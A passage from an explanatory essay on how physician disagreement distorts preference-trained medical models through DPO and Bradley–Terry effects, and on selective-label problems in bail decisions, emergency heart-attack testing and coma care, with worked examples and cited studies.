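Study design partly explains the order of the rows. The physicians in *MedPRMBench* started from the same proposed labels, which may have made their answers more similar, while Chandak and colleagues wrote dilemmas with no dominant option. But the German study found a similar contrast within one panel. Its ten physicians agreed fairly well on whether an answer was correct but poorly on how difficult the question was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). Physicians seem to agree more about facts than about evaluations, and preference data consist mostly of evaluations.

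### Four sources of disagreement

A few careless or unusually harsh physicians explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench, although developers usually assume that carelessness is the cause. Removing the votes of the seven most atypical physicians lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points, and consistent differences in leniency accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in judgements. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case. That remainder includes both momentary slips and physicians' considered reactions to a case, which can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis for only 53 percent of the borderline ones. Random error may therefore be a large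 part of the remainder.

Physicians who agree about the medicine can still grade an answer differently when the question is ambiguous. For example, if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, one physician may picture a toddler and another a ten-year-old, and they will grade the same dose differently. Other physicians had tagged some of the HealthBench conversations for uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0 percent of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. They split on 13.4 percent of cases where the question was complete but medicine had no settled answer, possibly because they agree that a good response to such a question admits the uncertainty. However, the tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians split.

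Physicians also set different thresholds. Jafari and colleagues asked the psychiatrists to rate how clearly each response stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI, and so gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied with responses that recommended professional help and weren't presented as therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96 percent of the responses that the second rated a 4.

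Someone who gives nearly every answer a 2 has no preference between most of them, so preference pairs remove this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement that comes from different tolerance for risk. A physician who fears a missed heart attack will prefer "go to hospital now" to "see your doctor tomorrow", and a colleague who worries more about needless admissions will prefer the opposite. The psychiatrists' ratings differed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on those about attention deficit disorder (an average deviation of 0.60 points against 0.46), and Jafari and colleagues suggest that differing risk tolerance is the likely reason.

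Physicians from different schools of practice can disagree in ways that more careful rating would not settle. Jafari and colleagues interviewed three psychiatrists with different orientations about their ratings. One said the first question was always whether a response could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and warned that a safe but cold response may make them close the chat. The third looked for awareness of the user's culture. Given a cold, safe response and a warm, slightly riskier one, the first two would probably choose differently, and each could defend the choice. Because the psychiatrists were picked to have different orientations, the study shows that such disagreement exists but not how common it is. They also explained their ratings afterwards, so they may have found principles for choices they made on impulse.

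### How a 60 percent majority becomes 98 percent

The earlier 70–30 example showed that direct preference optimisation (DPO) can exaggerate a majority preference. Now suppose that 60 percent of physicians prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split with

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

As before, the optimal model is proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), so

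π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) · e^(0.405/β) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) · 1.5^(1/β).

If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the first factor is 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are then 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, and the trained model gives answer A 98 percent of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and note that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a trained model would give the majority's answer if the reference model were equally likely to give either one.

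| Physicians who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that β in DPO is the penalty on the model's drift divided by the amount of noise in the annotators' choices. If the penalty stays fixed, a developer who lowers β is in effect assuming that physicians' choices are noisier, and that even a 60–40 split reflects a large difference in quality. That assumption is reasonable if the noise is real, but wrong if 40 percent of physicians belong to another school of thought.

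The result also depends on the reference model. If it wrote B 58 times as often as A before training, the trained model with β = 0.1 would write them equally often. If it already wrote A 90 percent of the time, even β = 1 would raise that to 93 percent, well above the physicians' 60. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this second distortion and shows that replacing the Kullback–Leibler penalty with related ones does not remove it. So preference optimisation does not always make a model's answers more concentrated than people's own, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also points out. Whether it does depends on the scores, the reference model and the human answers used for comparison.

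Developers rarely train to the optimum, and stopping early weakens the effect. Let d be the amount by which A's log-ratio exceeds B's. With β = 0.1, d rises from 0 toward an optimum of 0.405/0.1 ≈ 4.05. The model reproduces the physicians' 60–40 split when d is 0.405, a tenth of the way there, and by halfway it gives A 88 percent of the time. The slope of the average DPO loss with respect to d is −β · (0.6 − σ(βd)), which starts at −0.01. For a pair on which every physician prefers A, it starts at −0.05. Training therefore initially moves contested pairs like this one a fifth as fast as unanimous ones, and a short run affects them less. In a real network, training on each pair also shifts the others, so no single stopping point would match the vote on every question.

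The calculation assumes that many physicians judged the same pair, or that the model treats similar pairs alike. A work record has only one label per pair. If a large model memorises the pairs individually, no conflicting label offsets the recorded one, and the DPO loss pushes d upward without limit.

### Hidden groups and the choice of pairs

When there are three possible answers, the one that most physicians rank first can lose. Suppose a patient reports mild chest pain after exercise, and a model could (A) send the patient to hospital at once, (B) recommend seeing a doctor tomorrow, or (C) recommend rest. Cautious physicians, who make up 55 percent of the total, rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 45 percent rank them B, C, A.

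In direct comparisons A wins against B by 55 to 45 and against C by the same margin. Now fit a single score per answer, with all three pairs compared equally often. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every answer y

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other answers z = average share of physicians who prefer y to z.

The left side rises with r(y), so the answer with the highest average share gets the highest score. The average share is (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55 for A, (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725 for B and (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225 for C. B scores highest because every physician prefers it to C.

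This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each physician gives 2 points to the top answer, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last. A averages 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 points, B averages 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45, and C averages 0.45. Solving the equations with A's score set to 0 gives B about 0.53 and C about −0.99. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, the trained model recommends B about 200 times (e^5.3) as often as A, although most physicians prefer A.

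Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference learning follows the Borda count whenever hidden context influences the choices. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input, including private information and the rater's identity, mood or school of practice. Here it is whether the physician belongs to the cautious group. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the fitted scores still rank the answers by their average value to the raters. Carelessness often adds this kind of noise, but a division into schools does not, because it raises the value of some answers and lowers that of others.

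The choice of pairs can also change which answer wins, even if no physician's preferences change. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the Bradley–Terry fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the chest-pain example, A comes first only if physicians compare A with B more than four and a half times as often as they compare either one with C. A wins if the developer drops C from the data, but B's lead grows if the developer samples many paraphrases of C, because every physician prefers B to each paraphrase. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models readily produce such near-copies, so the number of variants in a dataset may reflect how a developer generated the answers.

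B may still be a good choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 percent rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. But the rankings don't show how serious each mistake would be. If an unnecessary hospital visit takes up an afternoon and a missed heart attack kills the patient, A may be better however the physicians vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has. In their example of a chatbot for university applicants, a well-off majority would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the model learns to leave out information that the minority badly needs.

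### Whether reward models notice contested pairs

A reward model could in principle reflect disagreement by giving two contested answers nearly equal scores. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models do this, using two datasets of general chatbot questions with three to five annotators per pair of responses. The annotators were not physicians, but the datasets kept each annotator's vote. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues analysed by hand, length was the most common cause of disagreement, and errors in a response contributed to only 14 percent of disagreements in one dataset and 24 percent in the other.

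The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models and tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores identified the pairs physicians disagreed about. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49 for the Bradley–Terry models, and 0.40 and 0.49 for two large public reward models, so the gaps weren't useful for identifying contested pairs. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label didn't help, although the votes contained information about the disagreement.

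Physicians' disagreements are also hard to predict from text. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to identify the HealthBench cases on which physicians disagreed. They scored 0.58 using features such as length and wording, and 0.49 using numerical representations of the text from a general-purpose model. An earlier study they cite, on eye scans for diabetic damage, reached 0.78, so the difficulty may be specific to open-ended answers.

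Finished language models don't reflect the physicians' disagreements either. Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each dilemma ten times. A typical dilemma split the 25 physicians about 18 to 7, but the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of dilemmas. Models were also no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most (the average correlation was −0.005). The comparison is not entirely fair, since one physician asked ten times might be just as consistent. But patients who ask the same model mostly get the same recommendation, even where different physicians would give different ones. The study did not examine training, so it doesn't show whether preference optimisation causes this consistency.

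### What majority labels do well

Many developers take the majority vote on each pair and discard the rest. This works well when the disagreement comes from random error. If each physician picks the correct drug dose 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and the majority of five 94 percent. A model that reproduced individual physicians' choices would recommend the wrong dose for one patient in five.

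Slocum and colleagues, who argue for preserving minority views, concede part of this. Their models performed best when trained to favour the majority more than its share of the vote but less than standard DPO does. They suggest that one reason is noise in the dataset, whose raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons. Much of that disagreement is thought to be random. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking the majority on each pair before fitting ranks the answers by how many comparisons they win. Majority labels therefore also put A back in first place in the chest-pain example, because it wins both of its comparisons.

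A majority label records 51 percent and 99 percent agreement identically. Small panels also distort the result. If 60 percent of all physicians prefer A, a panel of three has a majority for A 65 percent of the time, and DPO with β = 0.1 then turns that 65 percent into 99.8 percent. A panel of two has no majority when it splits, and 94 percent of HealthBench cases have exactly two graders.

### Alternatives and their costs

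A developer can weight each side of the loss by its share of the votes, so that a 60–40 pair counts 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This requires several physicians per pair. Even with ten, a true share of 60 percent will show up as 40 percent or less, or as 80 percent or more, about a third of the time. DPO also still exaggerates the majority's share unless the developer changes the loss. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty on drift into two parts, one that keeps the model close to π₀ and one, with weight α, that rewards varied output. The optimal model is then proportional to π₀^(β/α) · p^(1/α), where p is the share of raters who prefer the answer. If α = 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model matches the physicians' 60–40 split. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives each pair its own β, which would allow a developer to use a higher value for contested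 pairs.

Matching the vote shares is a strange goal for medical advice, though. If a model sends six of ten identical patients to hospital and four home, it accurately reflects how physicians are divided, but the choice of which patients go to hospital is arbitrary. Giving every patient the same answer and explaining why physicians differ would usually be more useful.

Modelling groups or individuals separately avoids averaging across schools, if the data identify who made each choice. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show why matching overall agreement is not enough. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large second group prefer an answer, a model that predicts 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second is wrong about both but still matches the overall 50 percent. They also warn that smaller groups leave fewer people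 to estimate from. Chandak and colleagues had this problem when they inferred each physician's priorities among autonomy, benefit, harm and justice. After each physician had made 50 decisions, a statistical test could distinguish the priorities of only 11 of the 25 from equal weighting. When groups are modelled separately, someone must also decide which group's answer each patient gets.

Reward models can also learn a distribution of scores for each answer, where the mean represents its quality and the spread represents how much people differ about it. When Zhang and colleagues trained such models on all the votes, AUROC for detecting contested pairs rose to between 0.58 and 0.65, which is better than guessing but too low to rely on. The best of these models predicted annotators' choices as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model.

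Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread in predicted scores to make a reward model more cautious. They combined preferences from raters who judged helpfulness with preferences from raters who judged harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on these data scored the dangerous response higher 25 percent of the time on prompts designed to elicit dangerous content. With a model that learned a range of scores for each response, ranking responses by the bottom of that range reduced the figure to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. Most of the improvement came from using the bottom of the range, since ranking by the same model's average scores put the dangerous response first 32 percent of the time. In medicine, the same rule would favour answers that no school of physicians considers terrible.

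Comparisons alone do not determine the spread of physicians' scores. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, are enough to determine both quantities. If 84 percent of physicians call an answer acceptable, 50 percent call it good, and scores follow a bell curve, the mean score lies at the "good" threshold and the spread equals the distance between the two thresholds. This method requires a second round of labelling. Fang and colleagues took these labels from other models, which would bring those models' biases into the estimate.

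Noise-robust losses assume that a fraction ε of the labels are accidental reversals and correct for them. If a share p of physicians truly prefers A, the observed share is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so the corrected share is (observed − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With 60 percent observed and ε = 0.2, the corrected share is 67 percent. With ε = 0.4 it is 100 percent, which means the correction treats every vote for B as a mistake. These losses work well when the minority votes are careless errors, but when physicians follow different schools of thought, they understate the minority's share. They also need an estimate of ε, which the votes alone can't provide. Asking some physicians to judge the same case twice, a test that Borgohain and Mariathas recommend, would supply one.

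Finally, a developer can send contested cases back to physicians. In the German study, one more rating gave the panel a verdict on 2,537 of the 2,770 judgements that had been left open, or 92 percent, though the extra rating may have been as fallible as the others. When each pair has only one label, the developer must first guess which pairs are contested. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train several preference models on the same data and look for pairs on which their predictions differ. They separate near-ties, where a wrong prediction matters little, from pairs on which the models reverse a clear human preference. They tested the method with a simulated judge instead of people, and it cannot detect an error that all the models have learned.

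Discussion works best for ambiguous questions, because physicians can notice that they pictured different patients and add the missing fact to the prompt. It is expensive, and it helps less when physicians disagree on principle. The three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and comparing practice ratings before they began, but still applied three different standards.

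## Bail and emergency medicine, where the decision hides the outcome

A judge deciding on bail often cannot find out whether the decision was right, whereas physicians who disagree about a patient can sometimes wait and see which of them was right. The record will eventually show whether a defendant released before trial committed another crime, but if the judge jails a defendant because a new crime seems likely, nobody will find out whether it would have happened.

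This is the selective labels problem, and it extends beyond the courts. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the examples of a lender, who sees repayment only on loans it makes, and an employer, who sees job performance only from people it hires. The missing outcomes make a model hard to test as well as to train. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the test data come from the same decision system that developers want to improve.

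### A model that is accurate only on released defendants

Let X be what the record contains about a defendant, and let Z be 1 if the judge released the defendant and 0 if not. Let Y\* be 1 if the defendant would offend when released, and 0 otherwise. The record contains only

Y = Z · Y\*.

For a released defendant, Y equals Y\*. For a jailed defendant, Y is 0 whatever Y\* is, so a zero can mean either that the defendant was released and committed no misconduct or that they were jailed and had no opportunity to.

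A developer can avoid counting jailed people as harmless by training only on released defendants. But as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the model then estimates P(Y\* = 1 | X, Z = 1), the risk among people with a given file whom a judge chose to release. The court needs P(Y\* = 1 | X), the risk among everyone with that file.

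Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. In court, the judges learn that 200 of them have threatened a witness, which the files don't mention. The judges jail those 200 and release the rest.

| Defendants | Number | Would offend if released | Outcome in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, released | 800 | 80 (10%) | Yes |
| Threat, jailed | 200 | 120 (60%) | No |

A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10 percent risk for everyone with this file. Its yes-or-no prediction would be no offence, which would be right for 90 percent of the released defendants but only 40 percent of the jailed ones. Testing the model on other released defendants would not reveal this error. If the county released everyone with a predicted risk below 15 percent, it would expect 100 offences from these 1,000 people, but there would be 200.

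Private information causes the error here, as it did with doctors' edits to clinical notes. If the judges had picked the 200 at random, the released defendants would have been typical of the whole group, and the model would have correctly estimated 20 percent.

Outcomes can also be missing for an entire type of case. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so the record may contain no released defendants like them. Any prediction for these defendants is an extrapolation, even if the record includes everything the judge knew. Statistical corrections usually assume positivity, which means that every type of case has some chance of revealing its outcome. This assumption fails when experts always make the decision that hides the outcome for a type of case.

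### Decision labels and outcome labels

Every defendant has a recorded decision, so a developer can avoid the missing outcomes by training on the decisions instead. The model then predicts what a judge would do, including the mistakes that most judges make.

Suppose judges jail 70 percent of defendants charged with an offence that sounds frightening, although only 5 percent of those they release offend again. On a charge that sounds less frightening, they jail 20 percent, and 30 percent of those they release offend again. A model trained on the judges' decisions will recommend jail more often for the first charge, while a model trained on outcomes will recommend it more often for the second. The outcome model corrects the judges' error, provided that jailed defendants on each charge resemble the released ones. If judges jailed everyone on the first charge, there would be no outcomes for that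 charge to correct the error.

Outcome labels can also be too narrow. Workers at a child-abuse hotline decide which calls a social worker should investigate. Models for this task predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home, since that is what the records contain. But a child who is not removed can still be at risk, in a family that needs some other kind of help. The visit may also reduce the risk, so a correct decision to investigate can look like a false alarm. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "construct gap" for this mismatch between the recorded outcome and the purpose of the decision. The paper also describes a health programme that used predicted costs to measure patients' needs. Black patients often had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so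 a model that predicted costs accurately could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

### New York's bail judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York City's judges with a model trained on outcomes. Their data covered about 758,000 bail decisions for people arrested between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers used failure to appear as their main outcome and called it "crime" for short. Judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those released failed to appear.

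The model combined many decision trees, fitted to data on released defendants. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or sex. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released defendants failed to appear. This finding does not depend on any assumption about jailed defendants, because it concerns released defendants, whose outcomes were recorded.

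It is harder to show that the model would make better decisions. The record contains outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model released someone a judge had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to address this. Some judges released many more defendants than others, although chance largely determined which judge heard which case.

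For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, of whom 12 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. The model then jails the 20 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 80. That leaves 60 released, as many as under the strict judge, and the outcomes for all 60 are on record because the lenient judge released them. If only 3 of them failed to appear, the model had fewer failures to appear than the strict judge with the same number of people in jail.

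In New York, stricter judges chose the additional defendants they jailed from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than choosing the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if stricter judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have prevented the same number of failures to appear while jailing only 48 percent as many additional defendants, or achieved a 76 percent larger reduction while jailing the same number.

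This comparison assumes that strict and lenient judges receive similar cases and are about equally good at judging what the file omits. If lenient judges were unusually good at recognising hidden risk, the people they released would be safer than expected from their files, and the model would look better than it was. The method also covers only people whom lenient judges release, so it can test a rule that is stricter than those judges, but it can't show what would happen if someone whom every judge jails were released.

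The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that reconsidered every defendant. It suggested that the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without changing the number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. For these figures, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar files. This step would go wrong in the witness example. They also had to consider that judges may care about more than attendance. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities in jailing.

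Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the case file alone. The model outperformed the judges, even though they also saw the defendants in court. On average, whatever made a judge depart from the usual decision for a given file, such as mood or the defendant's appearance, added more error than information. This suggests that jailed defendants were not much riskier than released defendants with the same file, which gives the simulation some support. But a model trained this way still reproduces the errors that judges share.

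Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a minimum, so the other judges may make such mistakes too.

### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors who suspect a heart attack can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a specialist threads a thin tube to the heart and looks for blocked arteries. Only the patients they test have a result. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan (who also worked on the bail study) and Obermeyer asked whether doctors were testing the right people.

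They used records of roughly 250,000 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital. They trained a model on the tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to a stent or bypass surgery, the usual treatments for a blocked artery. They then applied the model to untested patients too and compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions.

Doctors had tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. They had also left many high-risk patients untested. These untested patients have no test results, but they are easier to study than jailed defendants because their later heart attacks and deaths can still be recorded. Many later had serious heart problems or died, so the doctors were not simply acting on private information that these patients were safe.

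Doctors on some shifts order more tests than doctors on others, and patients have little control over which shift they get. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this variation much as the bail study used lenient and strict judges. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die, but low-risk patients gained no detectable benefit.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found evidence that errors in judgement help explain both mistakes. Doctors seemed to use too simple a model of risk, with too few facts about the patient. They also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Chest pain does indicate risk, but doctors tested patients who had it more often than its predictive value justified. Financial incentives can't easily explain both over-testing and under-testing, because a hospital that earned money from tests would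 have a reason to test low-risk patients but no reason to neglect high-risk ones.

Because these are shared errors, a model trained on doctors' testing decisions would learn them. Suppose doctors test 40 percent of a group with chest pain whose true risk is 3 percent, and 10 percent of a group without chest pain whose true risk is 12 percent. A model that copied these rates would also test the lower-risk group more often. A model trained on test results could avoid this error, but its labels depend partly on doctors' decisions. If cardiologists insert stents in patients who don't need them, those tests will count as successful in the record.

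### Coma patients whose treatment stopped

In intensive care, a decision can replace the outcome of interest with a different one. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The record then shows the death, but not whether the patient would have woken up with continued treatment.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients from one medical centre. The outcome under continued treatment was known for 1,068 of them. Of these, 726 recovered consciousness and survived to leave hospital, and 342 did not recover. The outcome was unknown for the other 1,429 because either doctors had limited treatment or another event, such as organ failure or a second cardiac arrest,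 had cut the recovery short.

Earlier researchers often counted all such deaths as failures to recover. In this dataset, that would produce 1,771 non-recoveries, and in about four-fifths of them nobody observed whether the patient could have recovered. A model trained on these labels would largely learn when doctors had withdrawn treatment. If they had usually withdrawn it from patients over 80, the model would predict that patients over 80 don't recover. Doctors who trusted that prediction would then withdraw treatment from more of these patients, and the resulting deaths would seem to confirm it.

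Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from an earlier clinical study. Three to five experts read a summary of each of the 1,429 cases and estimated how likely the patient would have been to recover with continued treatment, choosing from seven categories that ranged from no chance to more likely than not. The researchers converted each category to a probability and averaged the probabilities for each case to get p̃. These averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. If two experts' answers convert to 1 percent and a third's to 75 percent, the average is about 26 percent, which doesn't match any of their estimates.

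The training loss combines the two kinds of evidence. Let f(x) be the model's predicted probability of recovery for a patient with record x. Then

loss = prediction error on known outcomes + λ · average of (f(x) − p̃)² over patients with unknown outcomes.

With λ = 0, the model does not use the experts' estimates, and a larger λ moves its predictions closer to them. A second setting, w, gives extra weight to patients known not to have recovered, because patients whose treatment stopped are probably more like them than like the patients who recovered.

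The table compares five models. AUROC is the chance that a patient who recovered gets a higher prediction than one who did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column gives the average distance from the experts' estimates for the patients with unknown outcomes. XGBoost is a widely used method based on decision trees.

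| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, with experts' estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, λ = 0.5, w = 8 | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, λ = 4, w = 32 | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

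The five models have almost the same AUROC, but the networks at λ = 0 and λ = 4 make very different predictions for the patients whose treatment stopped. The λ = 0 network's predictions differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because they are higher. That network learned from a group in which 68 percent recovered, and it had only nine facts about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and a motor score. It did not have the scans and other bedside evidence that led doctors to stop treatment.

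The network at λ = 4 matches the experts closely, but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes are poor. Predicting 68 percent for all of these patients would give a Brier score of 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 0.22. The λ = 4 network's score of 0.407 is much worse than that, and the λ = 0.5 network's is slightly worse. Both networks still have good AUROCs because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, and moving nearly all of them toward zero can preserve that order. The λ = 4 network also gave very low predictions to patients whom every expert had put above 1 percent, a threshold that matters in decisions about life support.

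Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can agree with the experts and still be inaccurate. Like the doctors who treated the patients, the experts never find out whether someone who died after withdrawal would have recovered. If the profession is too pessimistic, the experts' estimates probably will be too, and a larger λ will make the model more pessimistic.

### Bounds on what is missing

Researchers who don't want to guess the missing outcomes can calculate how much they could matter. In the witness example, 80 percent of defendants were released and 10 percent of those offended. If q is the unknown share of jailed defendants who would have offended, the overall risk is

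0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × q.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the risk lies between 8 and 28 percent. Both the true figure of 20 percent and the model's 10 percent fall inside that range. The same calculation gives a much wider range for the coma patients. The data alone show only that, with continued treatment, at least 726/2,497 of them, or 29 percent, and at most (726 + 1,429)/2,497, or 86 percent, would have recovered.

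Even a wide range of possible risks can sometimes show which prediction would be wrong less often. To make as few wrong yes-or-no predictions as possible, a court should predict no offence whenever the risk is below 50 percent. If the range is 8 to 28 percent, the risk is below that threshold whatever the jailed defendants would have done if released, so a model that predicts an offence for this group makes more errors than necessary. A range of 40 to 70 percent is inconclusive because the risk could be on either side of the threshold.

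Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to fairness between two groups. They describe a model by three numbers: its expected error in each group and the difference between the groups on some fairness measure. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the fairness–accuracy frontier.

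Without the missing outcomes, neither the frontier nor any model's position is known exactly. Liu and colleagues test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current model on the frontier. They must calculate the current model's errors and its rivals' errors from the same assumed outcomes, because otherwise the comparison could rest on contradictory assumptions. If no set puts the current model on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative model that reduces errors in both groups without making fairness worse, whatever the missing outcomes are.

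This result makes no assumption about why judges released some people and jailed others. It does require that accuracy be measured by the rate of wrong yes-or-no predictions, and fairness by the difference in how often each group gets a given decision. With other measures, Liu and colleagues locate the frontier only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that released and jailed people with the same file have the same risk. They must also assume that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The witness example violates the first assumption, and a rule that denies bail for murder violates the second. Their October 2026 draft does not yet apply the theory to real records.

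### Treating agreement as a label

When experts always make the same decision in a certain kind of case, lenient and strict deciders no longer differ, and the bounds are at their widest. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed using this agreement as evidence. They reasoned that if every hotline worker would decline to investigate a certain kind of call, the workers probably know that the child is safe.

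Their method begins with a model that predicts the workers' decisions, which have no missing labels. Let Z now be 1 if a worker investigates the call. The developer keeps every call with a known outcome and adds those that workers almost never investigate, labelled as safe:

training data = {(x, y) where Z = 1} together with {(x, 0) where P(Z = 1 | x) < ε}.

In their experiments, ε was 0.05. For bail, the added label would be "would offend", because jailing someone implies that prediction. The developer can then correct for the remaining imbalance by weighting each known outcome by 1/P(Z = 1 | x). If workers investigate a quarter of a certain kind of call, each investigated call of that kind counts four times. The weights are correct only if the file contains every relevant fact the workers used.

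The researchers tested the method on records of 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The method hardly changed the model's performance, partly because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to decline. The researchers then altered the records so that workers declined many more calls and every declined call was safe. A model trained only on known outcomes did badly on the declined calls, and adding the workers' decisions corrected this. Because the alteration guaranteed that the workers were right, this test shows that the method works when agreement among workers reflects knowledge, but not whether real workers' agreement does.

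Most organisations record only one expert's decision per case, which makes it hard to measure whether experts agree. Even if hundreds of similar calls led to the same decision, one person on the night shift might have handled them all. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) use influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if some training records were given more or less weight. Their method infers that workers agree when the records of many workers support a confident prediction, but not when the prediction depends on one or two.

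The model then learns from workers' decisions where they agree and from recorded outcomes in the other cases. On the hotline data, this significantly improved precision for a group of cases that workers considered high-risk but a model trained on removals from the home did not. The workers' decisions can help close the construct gap in such cases because they reflect harms that the recorded outcome leaves out.

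Both papers assume that agreement among experts indicates correctness, but the later one states that experts may agree because they share a bias or a false belief. The observed data can't rule this out unless the experts were only trying to predict the recorded outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the adopted decisions treat demographic groups differently, but don't consider this check conclusive.

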